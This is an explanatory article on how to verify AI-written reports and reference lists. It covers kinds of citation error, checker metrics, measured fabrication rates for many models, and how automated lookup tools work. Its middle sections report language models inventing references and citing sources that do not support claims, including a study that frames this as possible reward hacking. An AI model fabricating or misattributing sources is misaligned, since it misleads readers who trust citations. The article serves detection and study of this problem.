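# Checking AI-written literature reviews and research reports claim by claim

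## What there is to check in an AI-written report

People now use language models, AI systems that generate text, to write literature reviews, medical summaries, legal briefs and research reports. Many of the longest reports come from deep research agents, AI systems that search many sources in steps and then write a report with references. Most readers won't repeat that search, so they tend to trust a statement that has a citation. In AI-written text, the cited source may not exist, or may not contain the claim. Checking a report claim by claim means finding out whether each statement has the support it appears to have.

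A short example shows what that involves. The paragraph below could come from a medical literature review, although the drug, the researchers and the studies are all imaginary:

> About a third of people over 60 have leg cramps at night. In a trial with 212 patients, Harlow and Singh (2016) found that tesmoline halved the number of cramps per week. Okafor (2019) found the drug safe in patients with kidney disease. Brandt and Lindqvist (2021) found the same benefit in pregnant women. Tesmoline is therefore a good first treatment for most patients.

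A claim is one checkable statement, usually a sentence or part of one. The second sentence makes two claims, one about the size of the trial and one about the effect of the drug, so the paragraph makes six claims in five sentences. A reference is the bibliography entry that identifies a source by its authors, title, journal, year and often a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a work. A citation is the link in the text between a claim and a reference, here a name and a year. A claim-source pair is one claim together with one source cited for it. The paragraph has three references but four claim-source pairs, because the trial by Harlow and Singh is cited for two claims.

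### Six kinds of error

If nearly everything that could be wrong with this paragraph were wrong, some of the errors would be much harder to find than others.

Brandt and Lindqvist never wrote the cited paper. Finding a fabricated reference like this takes no medical knowledge, only a bibliographic database and some patience. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe how the news team of the journal Nature did it by hand. The checker follows the link or DOI, then searches the web, then looks through the journal's archives, and calls the reference invalid only if none of these turns up the paper. Reading the entry closely is not enough, because a fabricated reference can look plausible. Naddaf and Quill examine an AI-generated reference to a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session mental health treatments. The listed first author does publish on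 that subject, the co-authors have published with the first author, the page range suits the volume, and the DOI begins the way that journal's DOIs begin.

Harlow and Singh did publish their trial, but in 2014 and in another journal. The entry is therefore a corrupted reference, and the checker has to compare it field by field with the record in the same database. Corrupted references can be hard to tell from fabricated ones. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, learned that a dental journal had cited a work of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the entry named Nature as the journal and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac suspected that an AI had invented the reference. A co-author of the dental paper called it a corrupted citation, and the journal corrected it to point to the preprint. In *Do AI chatbots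 find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a workable rule for such cases, which is to count a reference with a wrong detail as real if the rest of the entry clearly points to one specific study.

Okafor's paper is real and the entry is correct, but Okafor excluded patients with kidney disease from the study. Citing a real source for something it does not contain is misattribution. A database lookup will not reveal this error, and the abstract may well not mention the exclusion, so the checker needs the full text. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, break the task into three steps: find the part of the citing text that concerns the source, find the relevant passages in the source, and judge whether the two agree.

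*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts misattributions into nine categories, including a changed number, a reversed finding, a finding stretched beyond its scope and a source that supports only part of the claim. The paper also collects published cases. In one, researchers justified holding three focus groups by citing a supposed recommendation for that number. The cited study had only counted the focus groups in other people's research, where the number ranged from 1 to 96, and recommended nothing. The cited study's authors later checked 205 articles that cited it and found this kind of misreading in half of them. A citation to a paper on the wrong subject is much easier to spot. The language models tested in *How Are Citations Wrong?* recognised missing evidence almost perfectly but were far worse at identifying partial support and shifts of scope.

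A reference can be real without fully supporting the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited AI answers to biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to a real work, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported it in part, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

The sentence about people over 60 has no citation. The checker first has to decide whether the claim needs one, which depends on what readers in the field already know. The checker then has to search for evidence and tell a good estimate from a poor one.

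The last sentence draws a conclusion from several sources, and it could be wrong even if all three studies exist and the paragraph reports them accurately. None of them compared tesmoline with another treatment, so "first treatment" rests on an unstated assumption. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) lists recovering such assumptions among the main tasks in checking an argument, along with locating the evidence for each claim and testing whether it supports the claim. To check a conclusion like this, a checker needs to compare all the sources and know the field well enough to notice what they leave open.

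An omitted study is the hardest problem to find. Suppose a trial with 1,400 patients found in 2022 that tesmoline has no effect, and the paragraph being checked leaves it out. Nothing in the paragraph points to the trial, so the checker must already know about it or run an independent search. *Verification of Citations*, an older paper on the subject, lists omitting relevant papers as a citation fault, along with incorrect references and misreported findings.

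Liu, Jin and colleagues measured omission by asking three chatbots questions from 20 systematic reviews and checking which of the reviews' studies the answers named. A systematic review searches for every study that meets criteria set in advance, and these 20 came from Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in such reviews of medical evidence. On average, a single answer named 39.2% of the studies included in the matching review. All 720 answers together still missed 114 of the 442 included studies. Each doubling of a trial's size went with 50% higher odds that a chatbot would mention it. The chatbots ran in ordinary chat mode, and deep research agents may do better.

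### Three checks, and how to score a checker

Three checks cover these errors. An existence check, normally a database lookup to see whether the referenced work exists, catches fabricated and corrupted references. A support check, which involves reading the cited source to see whether it backs the claim, catches misattribution. An open check tests a claim against the wider literature, beyond the sources the report cites. Uncited claims, conclusions drawn across sources and omitted studies all need an open check. The existence check comes first because nobody can read a source that does not exist. *CiteCheck* (2026), an automatic tool for existence checks, sorts references into exact matches, minor corruptions and fabrications, but does not check whether sources support the claims.

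Any checker, human or machine, misses some real errors and flags some sound items. In a hypothetical set of 200 claim-source pairs, 30 of them wrong, a checker could miss any of the 30 and wrongly flag any of the other 170.

| | Pair is wrong | Pair is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 24 | 17 | 41 |
| Checker passes it | 6 | 153 | 159 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the checker finds (24 of 30, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors (24 of 41, or 59%). The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker wrongly flags (17 of 170, or 10%). The six wrong pairs that the checker misses are escaped errors, which remain in the text.

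Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same checker is given 1,000 references and only 10 are bad, it catches 8 of the bad ones but also flags 99 of the 990 sound ones. Its precision drops to about 7%, although the checker is no worse than before.

The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) classed 939 citations in 50 survey papers on language models, 17.0% of the total, as "phantoms". The corrected version attributes most of that figure to faults in the auditing software, such as copying text past the end of valid DOIs. None of the 939 corresponded to a fabricated reference. A new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, all of which the first audit had missed. Among that many references, a checker with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 90 sound ones along with at most 13 fabricated ones. People therefore still have to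 check what a tool flags. When Nature's team examined the 100 publications that a screening tool had ranked most suspicious, the references in 22 of them turned out to be genuine.

Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing which errors the checker missed. One solution is to plant errors. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes AI agents that write and check papers, tested the agents by pointing citations at the wrong paper and widening claims beyond their evidence. The agents found every planted error in three repetitions, with no false alarms on the untouched citations and two on the untouched claims. It is uncertain how far this result carries over to natural errors, which may include kinds that nobody thought to plant.

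### References before language models

Bad references were a problem long before AI. F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of The New England Journal of Medicine, warned that the sources cited in medical writing may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) opens with that passage. Researchers who have tested the warning distinguish citation errors, which are mistakes in the bibliographic entry, from quotation errors, where the source does not support what the text attributes to it. "Quotation" in this literature includes paraphrase. The two terms correspond roughly to corrupted references and misattribution.

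For bibliographic errors, the broadest summary is Cochrane's *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, which drew on 66 surveys of reference accuracy and searched the literature up to 2007. The median survey found mistakes in 38% of references, but that figure includes minor ones, such as misspelled names, that seldom stop anyone from finding a paper. Severe corruption seems to have been much rarer. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), a study of computer science conferences, counted references in which more than half of the listed authors had not written the cited paper. It found none in the 2021 proceedings it covered and several in every one from 2025. Comparisons with AI text should therefore focus more on severe corruption, where the old baseline is close to zero, than on the overall error rate.

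*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) is the newest meta-analysis of quotation errors. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies with 32,074 quotations, from texts published between 1984 and 2022. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all, made up 8.0% of quotations, and minor errors 7.8%. One major error was a statement that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, keep an intact immediate memory span, which cited sources that never mention the syndrome. One minor error described 42 abscesses in 40 patients as "42 patients". The total also includes secondary quotations, where an author cites a review for a finding from an original study. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over four decades.

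Their earlier estimate, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), was much higher, at 25.4% in total and 11.9% for major errors. The difference comes from the denominator. Many studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references, although authors cite the average reference 1.56 times in a text. An article with 100 references therefore contains about 156 quotations, so ten wrong ones make an error rate of 6.4%, not 10%. For the update, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing number of quotations in 22 studies. With the same correction, the studies in the 2015 review yield 17.0%. The correction may be too large, because the studies that didn't need it average 21.5% and the corrected ones average 12.7%.

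A very different method produced almost the same result. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, showed 2,648 researchers a citation of their own work from an article published between 2018 and 2020. The researchers judged 16.6% of the citations wrong, with no significant difference between disciplines. Researchers who feel misquoted may be more likely to answer such a survey, but they know the cited work better than any outside rater.

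Single studies vary widely around these figures. *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) found errors in 25% of 250 sampled citations. Sarol and colleagues found errors in 39% of 3,063 citations of much-cited biomedical papers, but they also counted secondary quotations and citations too vague to show what the source was meant to support. Differences in what counts as an error probably explain much of the variation. Raters also agree poorly about minor errors. In the one study Jergas and Baethge found with separate figures, agreement on minor errors was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 8% for major errors is therefore the safer figure to compare AI text with.

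Jergas and Baethge excluded references whose source nobody could find, so their rates cover only real works. A fair comparison has to treat AI text the same way and report fabricated references separately. None of the 46 studies counted claims that needed a citation but lacked one, and Baethge and Jergas did not examine whether authors had chosen their sources selectively, so their meta-analysis provides no human figure for either failing.

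## How language models come to invent references, and how often

A language model can generate a reference from patterns it learned in training, or it can search the web and copy the details from the pages it retrieves. These two methods produce different kinds of errors, so a fabrication rate for one does not apply to the other.

### Generating a reference from memory

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and picks one of the likelier ones. This procedure does not involve checking a catalogue. That hardly matters for a famous paper, because its title, authors and year have appeared together so often in the training text that the true reference is also the most probable one. For an obscure paper, or for a claim that no paper supports, the most probable continuation may still be text that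 looks like a reference. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model combines author names, conference names and technical terms common in the field into an entry for a paper that nobody wrote. The result looks right because references follow such a rigid format.

Xu and colleagues found some evidence for this account by repeating a prompt: real references tended to come back, while fabricated ones tended to change. The papers that recurred most often were well known, such as the U-Net paper in computer vision. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a related finding by Agrawal and colleagues that models accurately recall who wrote real papers but give inconsistent author lists for fabricated ones.

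Models also seem to make up new references rather than repeat fabricated ones already in print. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 passages from published papers where nonexistent works had been cited, removed those references and asked models to supply replacements. The replacements shared almost no identifiers with the original fabrications, and their titles were not very similar either. A blacklist of known fabricated references would therefore miss most new ones.

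A model's memory of a paper can also be partly right, which produces a corrupted reference. Topaz and colleagues collected 7,581 references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the others, perhaps because much academic text names only the first author.

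Identifiers are even harder to get right, because nothing in a paper's title predicts the digits of its DOI. Topaz and colleagues describe a response in which a model gave the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular disease and fat tissue, but with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found 33 fabricated references that came with a DOI. Twelve of the DOIs did not work, and the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so testing only whether the link opens would not catch those 21.

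### Why a model answers at all

One explanation for why language models often invent a reference when they lack a suitable one is how developers train and test them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) summarises this argument from Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Training that rewards high scores on such tests will favour guessing.

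Naboulsi tested whether something like this happens with references. The experiments compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the same models after post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The 900 questions covered US case law, medicine and computing-related science. A third asked for well-known works, a third for obscure ones, and a third for works that do not exist. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it.

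A second experiment changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models. It lowered fabrication in the three original base models but raised it in a fourth, added later. Across the first twelve models, the effect of asking for citations differed by 47.8 percentage points between post-trained and base models. Longer answers cannot explain all of the effect, because asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a smaller one.

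It remains unclear whether reward is the cause. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where an honest answer is least available, but the data did not show that pattern. Training to follow instructions could also explain the results, since a model trained that way will supply five references when someone asks for five. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the language model that judged the references sometimes failed to find real works, which inflates some of the fabrication rates.

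Anyone who commissions a report with many references may be asking for references the model doesn't have. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with a small test of newer systems, covering 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements contained more invalid references, but those written without citation requirements more often contained unsupported claims.

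### How often recalled references are fabricated

The first counts tested models that people have little reason to use now. Gravel and colleagues found that 41 of 59 medical references from ChatGPT did not exist. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reviews that study and five others, then reports a larger test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 42 short literature reviews on subjects typical of first-year university essays, and Walters and Wilder searched for all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Nearly all the fabricated articles were attributed to real journals. GPT-4 fabricated 70% of the book chapters it cited, but only 8% of the books.

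In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues tested the effect of topic by having GPT-4o, also since replaced, write two reviews on each of three mental disorders. It fabricated 4 of 68 references on major depression (6%), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%). This fits the idea that models recall heavily studied subjects better. But the 176 references came from only six documents, and references in the same document are not independent, so the differences are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Narrowing the question had no consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, the fabrication rate was higher in a review of digital treatments than in a general overview (46% against 17%), but for body dysmorphic disorder it was lower (24% against 32%).

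*GhostCite* has far more data on the same point. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. They extracted 331,809 references and searched for the titles in bibliographic databases and on the web, but half had no match. In a manual check of 400 unmatched references, 392 were invalid, so faulty matching explains few of the missing matches.

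The average fabrication rate ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics, which language models' training data probably covers well, to 80.2% in digital libraries. The rate varied even more by date, from 27.6% of references that the models dated to 2000 to 98.8% of those dated to 2025. Much of this rise is expected, because a model cannot recall papers that appeared after its training data ends. The pattern suggests that a checker who knows a model wrote without search should start with the newest references.

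Fabrication rates ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's small Hunyuan model. Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated 21.8% of its references and GPT-5 50.9%. The task was rather artificial, since the prompts required a fixed number of references and didn't allow a shorter list. All the leading models in this comparison now have successors.

Two medical tests from 2026 used somewhat newer models. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three chatbots, with web search switched off, for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes). The prompt told the models not to fabricate. Two experts checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4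 50%. Including corrupted references, the shares with any error were 23%, 69% and 73%.

Fabrication rates also varied widely between topics. Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull and nine of ten on a complication of brain haemorrhage. A model's overall rate is therefore a poor guide to any one reference list, even within a single medical specialty.

The other medical test, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026), drew its questions from American guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons and used ChatGPT-5 in its default form. Only 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated, but fewer than half were correct in every detail. In an earlier test of ChatGPT-4o mini on the hip fracture guideline, 7.9% were fabricated. The two tests used different prompts and differed in whether the model could browse the web, so comparing them cannot show whether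 ChatGPT improved.

### The widest test of recent models

Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026, without web search. Each model read biomedical passages with one reference missing and had to supply it in full. The test used 69 passages, including the 50 whose original references had been fabricated, and produced 24,518 usable responses. The researchers searched four indexes for every title, reviewed possible matches by hand and used no language model to classify the results.

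Overall, 55.4% of responses named a paper that does not exist. Another 30.9% gave a real paper with a working identifier, 12.0% gave a real title without a working identifier, and in 1.7% the model declined. These averages mix flagship systems with models small enough to run on a laptop, so they are not very informative. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a nonexistent paper, and 31.8% were correct in title, identifier, journal, year and authors. These newer models clearly did better than the set as a whole, though part of their advantage may come from more recent training data.

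Whenever the test included models of several sizes from one developer, the smallest gave real papers with working identifiers least often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them in 13.1% of its responses, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.6%. Free or cheap services may run on smaller models, so results for a developer's best model may not apply to what many people use. In legal work, fabrication rates for free and low-cost models are probably not improving, according to *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP.

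The top ranking depends on how one counts refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time, with a message that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. When it did answer, 21.3% of its responses were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom declined and had a fabrication rate of 13.0%. Besides Opus 4.8, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined often. A refusal is better for a writer who would otherwise paste the answer straight into a manuscript, because the writer has to search for a reference but doesn't introduce an error.

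Sonnet 4.5 had a low fabrication rate but often got reference details wrong. It gave a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of responses, almost the same share as Claude Opus 4.6 (77.6%), but all the details were correct in only 19.9% of its responses. Opus 4.6 got every detail right in 54.6% of responses, the best result of any model, and GPT-5.5 did so in 48.1%. Checking only that each paper exists would therefore miss many wrong author lists.

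The task may explain why these rates are so much higher than some of the others. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but here it gave a real paper with a working identifier in only 45.4% of responses. Part of the gap comes from the stricter standard, because Xu and colleagues compared only titles. The rest may arise because a model listing ten papers on a broad topic can stick to famous ones, whereas a model supporting one particular sentence may need a paper it recalls badly. Writing a literature review involves both kinds of task. The 50 passages built around nonexistent papers probably made the task harder than usual, since some may have no suitable source.

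The newest models in this test date from May 2026 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The 35.3% figure therefore applies to early 2026 and to models working from memory.

### Copying references from retrieved pages

A system that searches first receives a list of pages with their addresses, reads some of them and then writes an answer. This should prevent invented references, since the system cannot invent an address if it copies each one from a page it has opened. Early research systems such as WebGPT, which browsed the web to answer questions, collected references only from pages they had visited.

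Commercial products do not always follow that rule. Rao and colleagues suggest two ways retrieval may fail. The model may write an address from memory despite having search results, or it may blend the patterns of several retrieved addresses into a plausible new one. The researchers could not confirm either explanation because the companies do not disclose how their systems work. A third problem is that the search index may still list a page that has gone offline.

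Turning on search may not help either. Xu and colleagues ran their prompts with and without online search and found no consistent difference across the 13 models. They asked for up to 30 references at a time, which may be more than a quick search provides.

Rao and colleagues measured how often cited web addresses fail, using existing answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They analysed eight ordinary models with web search and two deep research agents. They requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a failed address as a dead link if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't.

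| System | Addresses | Failed to load | Invented | Dead link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
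| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The addresses in these rows add up to 23,269. Rao and colleagues give a total of 53,090 for the ten systems. That total may include other systems in the same dataset.

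Together, the two agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, and the eight search models invented 4.8%. Rao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate more, and suggest that errors may compound over many steps of searching and writing. But the evidence for agents in general is thin, because Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses and so dominates the combined rate. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the search models. The comparison within Google's products is more informative, since the agent invented 13.3% of its addresses and the same underlying model with ordinary search invented 4.8%.

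The gap is wider for whoever has to check the report, because the agents also cite more addresses. Google's agent cited an average of 113.1 per question, of which about 15 were invented and six were dead links. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search cited about 16 per answer, and on average fewer than one was invented. OpenAI's agent cited 41.2 per question, with one or two invented.

The split between invented addresses and dead links is also evidence of how a system works. About two thirds of the failed addresses from OpenAI's agent had once existed, which suggests that the agent was drawing on a real but outdated index. None of the failed addresses from the four OpenAI models with ordinary search had an archived copy. That would fit models writing addresses themselves, but there were only about 110 failures. The remedy for dead links is a fresher index, while invented addresses call for a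 rule against citing pages the system has not opened. Checking addresses after writing can catch both faults, and Rao and colleagues released a tool for this called urlhealth.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, which is doubtful. The Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages, and when such a page goes offline, this method counts it as invented, which pushes the rate up. The researchers also left out addresses that refused automated requests, but a later check with a real browser found that nearly all of those led to working sites, so few of them can be invented. It is safer to treat the 3% to 13% as estimates that could be somewhat too high.

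A second test covered 32 fields, with questions written by experts and answers from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 168,021 web addresses, 8.2% failed to load, and the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in medicine, it was 17.4%. These figures include dead links, and the researchers took the addresses from the search tools' records of results, so the failures may reflect the state of the search indexes more than invention by the models. Newer models have replaced all the systems in both tests.

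Even with these faults, search seems to help. Rao and colleagues cite a medical study by Wu and colleagues in which models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. But a valid address doesn't prove that the model used the page. Rao and colleagues also cite work by Wallat and colleagues in which, for up to 57% of citations from systems with retrieval, the model wrote the statement from memory and then cited a page that seemed to match. Checking that such a page exists isn't enough, because it may not support the statement.

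## Checking automatically that a reference exists

Software can check whether a referenced work exists by searching bibliographic databases for it. Each lookup takes about a second, and in a carefully written paper most references pass without human help. References with no clear match are harder to judge, because some are fabricated but others are real works that the databases lack or that the software failed to recognise.

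### From the reference list to a match

If the report is a PDF, the software first has to find the reference list, divide it into entries, and work out which part of each entry is the title, which part names the authors, and so on. Fixed rules often fail because journals format references so differently. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool that instead uses a small neural network to give each piece of an entry one of 18 labels, such as "author" or "journal". Other tools use a language model for this step.

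If the entry includes a DOI or another identifier, the software can look that up first. A working DOI may belong to another paper, so the corrected audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* retrieved the title registered under each DOI and compared it with the title in the reference. It did the same with identifiers from arXiv, a site where researchers post preprints, but compared both the first and the latest title because authors sometimes rename their preprints.

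If no identifier shows whether the reference exists, the software searches by title. Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, has records of more than 140 million works. Semantic Scholar, a search service run by the Allen Institute for AI, covers more than 200 million. OpenAlex combines records from Crossref, the biomedical database PubMed and other sources. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a tool that retrieves the three closest records from Crossref, then searches the other two services if the best match is poor or some detail differs.

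The search usually returns several candidates, so the software scores how closely each one resembles the reference. A reference passes if its best score reaches a threshold, and a person looks at the rest. In the corrected audit, software verified 8,645 of 9,281 references (93.1%), and 326 went to manual review. Of these 326, 13 were fabricated and four remained unresolved. Another 189 were real works that were in the databases, sometimes under a later title, and 79 were blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar material. The remaining 41 were real works: 19 were missing from the databases, 18 had damaged entries, and four had an altered title or author name.

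### A scoring rule at work

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used a simple scoring rule to check 69,557 references that ten language models had generated from memory:

score = 0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 100. Title similarity is the number of distinct words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both titles. Author overlap compares surnames. A reference counts as confirmed if it scores 80 or more in Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, as a probable match if it scores 65 to 79, and as hallucinated if it scores lower.

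As an example, suppose Harlow and Singh published "Tesmoline for night leg cramps: a randomised controlled trial", about an imaginary drug, in 2014. Suppose also that this paper is the closest record for every reference in the table, and that a reference gets either all the points for the year or none.

| Reference | Title (of 60) | Authors (of 20) | Year (of 20) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
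| Sound, all details correct | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | Confirmed |
| Sound, subtitle left out | 33 | 20 | 20 | 73 | Probable |
| Corrupted, wrong year and journal | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 | Confirmed |
| Corrupted, invented authors | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Confirmed |
| Fabricated (Brandt and Lindqvist, 2021) | 49 | 0 | 0 | 49 | Hallucinated |

Leaving out the subtitle lowers a correct reference's score by 27 points, because the short title has only five of the record's nine words. The fabricated reference is titled "Tesmoline for night leg cramps in pregnancy: a randomised controlled trial". This title contains all nine words of the real one plus two more, so its title similarity is 9/11, or 82%. If the fabricated reference had also been dated 2014, it would have scored 69 and counted as a probable match.

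Both corrupted references score exactly 80 and pass. The rule doesn't compare journals, and a reference with the correct title and year passes even if its author list is completely wrong. "Confirmed" therefore means little more than that a work with this title exists. This is a serious limit for text written from memory, which can combine a real title with an invented author list.

The choice of threshold also greatly affects the measured fabrication rate. Naser's main results count every reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated, which gives 41.7% overall. Counting the probable matches as real lowers this to 17.4%, and the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from 56.8% to 22.8%. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Naser had a language model with web search check 75 references from each group, and it judged all 75 of the confirmed ones, 71 of the probable ones and 8 of the hallucinated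 ones to be real.

Other tools weight the details differently. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (*Hallucination Detector*, 2026) tested one that gives 60% of the weight to the title, 25% to the authors and 15% to the journal. They ran it on 100 references from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which makes AI detection software, had flagged these references, and its staff had confirmed by hand that they were fabricated. The tool classed 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as verified.

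Mismatched authors exposed the fabricated references far more often than mismatched titles did. Among the 28 partial matches, the average title similarity to a real paper was 93.6 out of 100, while the average author score was 8.1. The six fabrications that passed all had titles almost identical to real ones. For two of these, the tool failed to extract any authors and used the title score instead. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving the author score more weight, or refusing to verify any reference with a poor author match.

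That change would cause some false alarms, which this test could not measure because it contained no sound references. Sakai and colleagues match on titles alone because reference lists often shorten author names or replace them with "et al.". The corrected audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found 67 references whose title resembled that of a real paper but whose authors seemed to differ. Only four of them were fabricated. A poor author match is a good reason to have a person check a reference, but it is weak evidence of fabrication by itself.

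### Where the lookup breaks down

Many errors arise while the software is extracting references, before it searches for them. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, describe building a checker called Hallucinator to screen conference submissions. Neither of the two existing PDF tools they tried could extract references reliably, so they wrote their own rules for 20 reference formats. New exceptions kept turning up, so they now collect recent arXiv papers every day and test the rules against the papers' source files.

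In the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, bad extraction damaged DOIs and also produced false entries. Of the 939 "phantoms", 208 matched no reference in the source files and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. The software also recovered no references from 16 of the 50 papers, so it missed the nine fabricated references they contained, out of 13 in total. It is better to check the source file or an export from a reference manager, if available, than the PDF.

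No database is complete. Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. OpenAlex is better for work in languages other than English, though Abbonato notes that the quality of its records varies. Stringhini and Blackburn found that technical reports are often missing from every database they used, as are papers from certain publishers in fields such as law and social science. Google Scholar covers more than any of these, but it blocks automated searches, so Hallucinator gives the user a Google Scholar link for checking each suspect reference by hand. Reports that cite many books, government documents or foreign-language sources will need more manual checking.

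These gaps do the most harm when a tool treats absence from a single database as proof that a reference doesn't exist. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 up to five lookups per reference in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of the bad references but also flagged 47.8% of the sound ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly, and its false alarm rate more than tripled when it could use a lookup tool instead of relying on memory.

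Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or its details contradict the record, and sending uncertain cases to a person. They also tested a two-stage system where rule-based software settles the clear cases and a language model investigates the rest. The best version caught 99.0% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the sound ones. These results are probably the best such a system could achieve, because the same researchers developed the software alongside the test.

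A database may also fail to respond. Most of these services limit the number of queries, and OpenAlex was down when Stringhini and Blackburn needed it on the day of a conference deadline. The tool that Neralla and colleagues tested gives a reference a score of zero when Semantic Scholar returns nothing, even if the service was overloaded. A good checker therefore reports "not checked" separately from "not found" and retries the unchecked references later.

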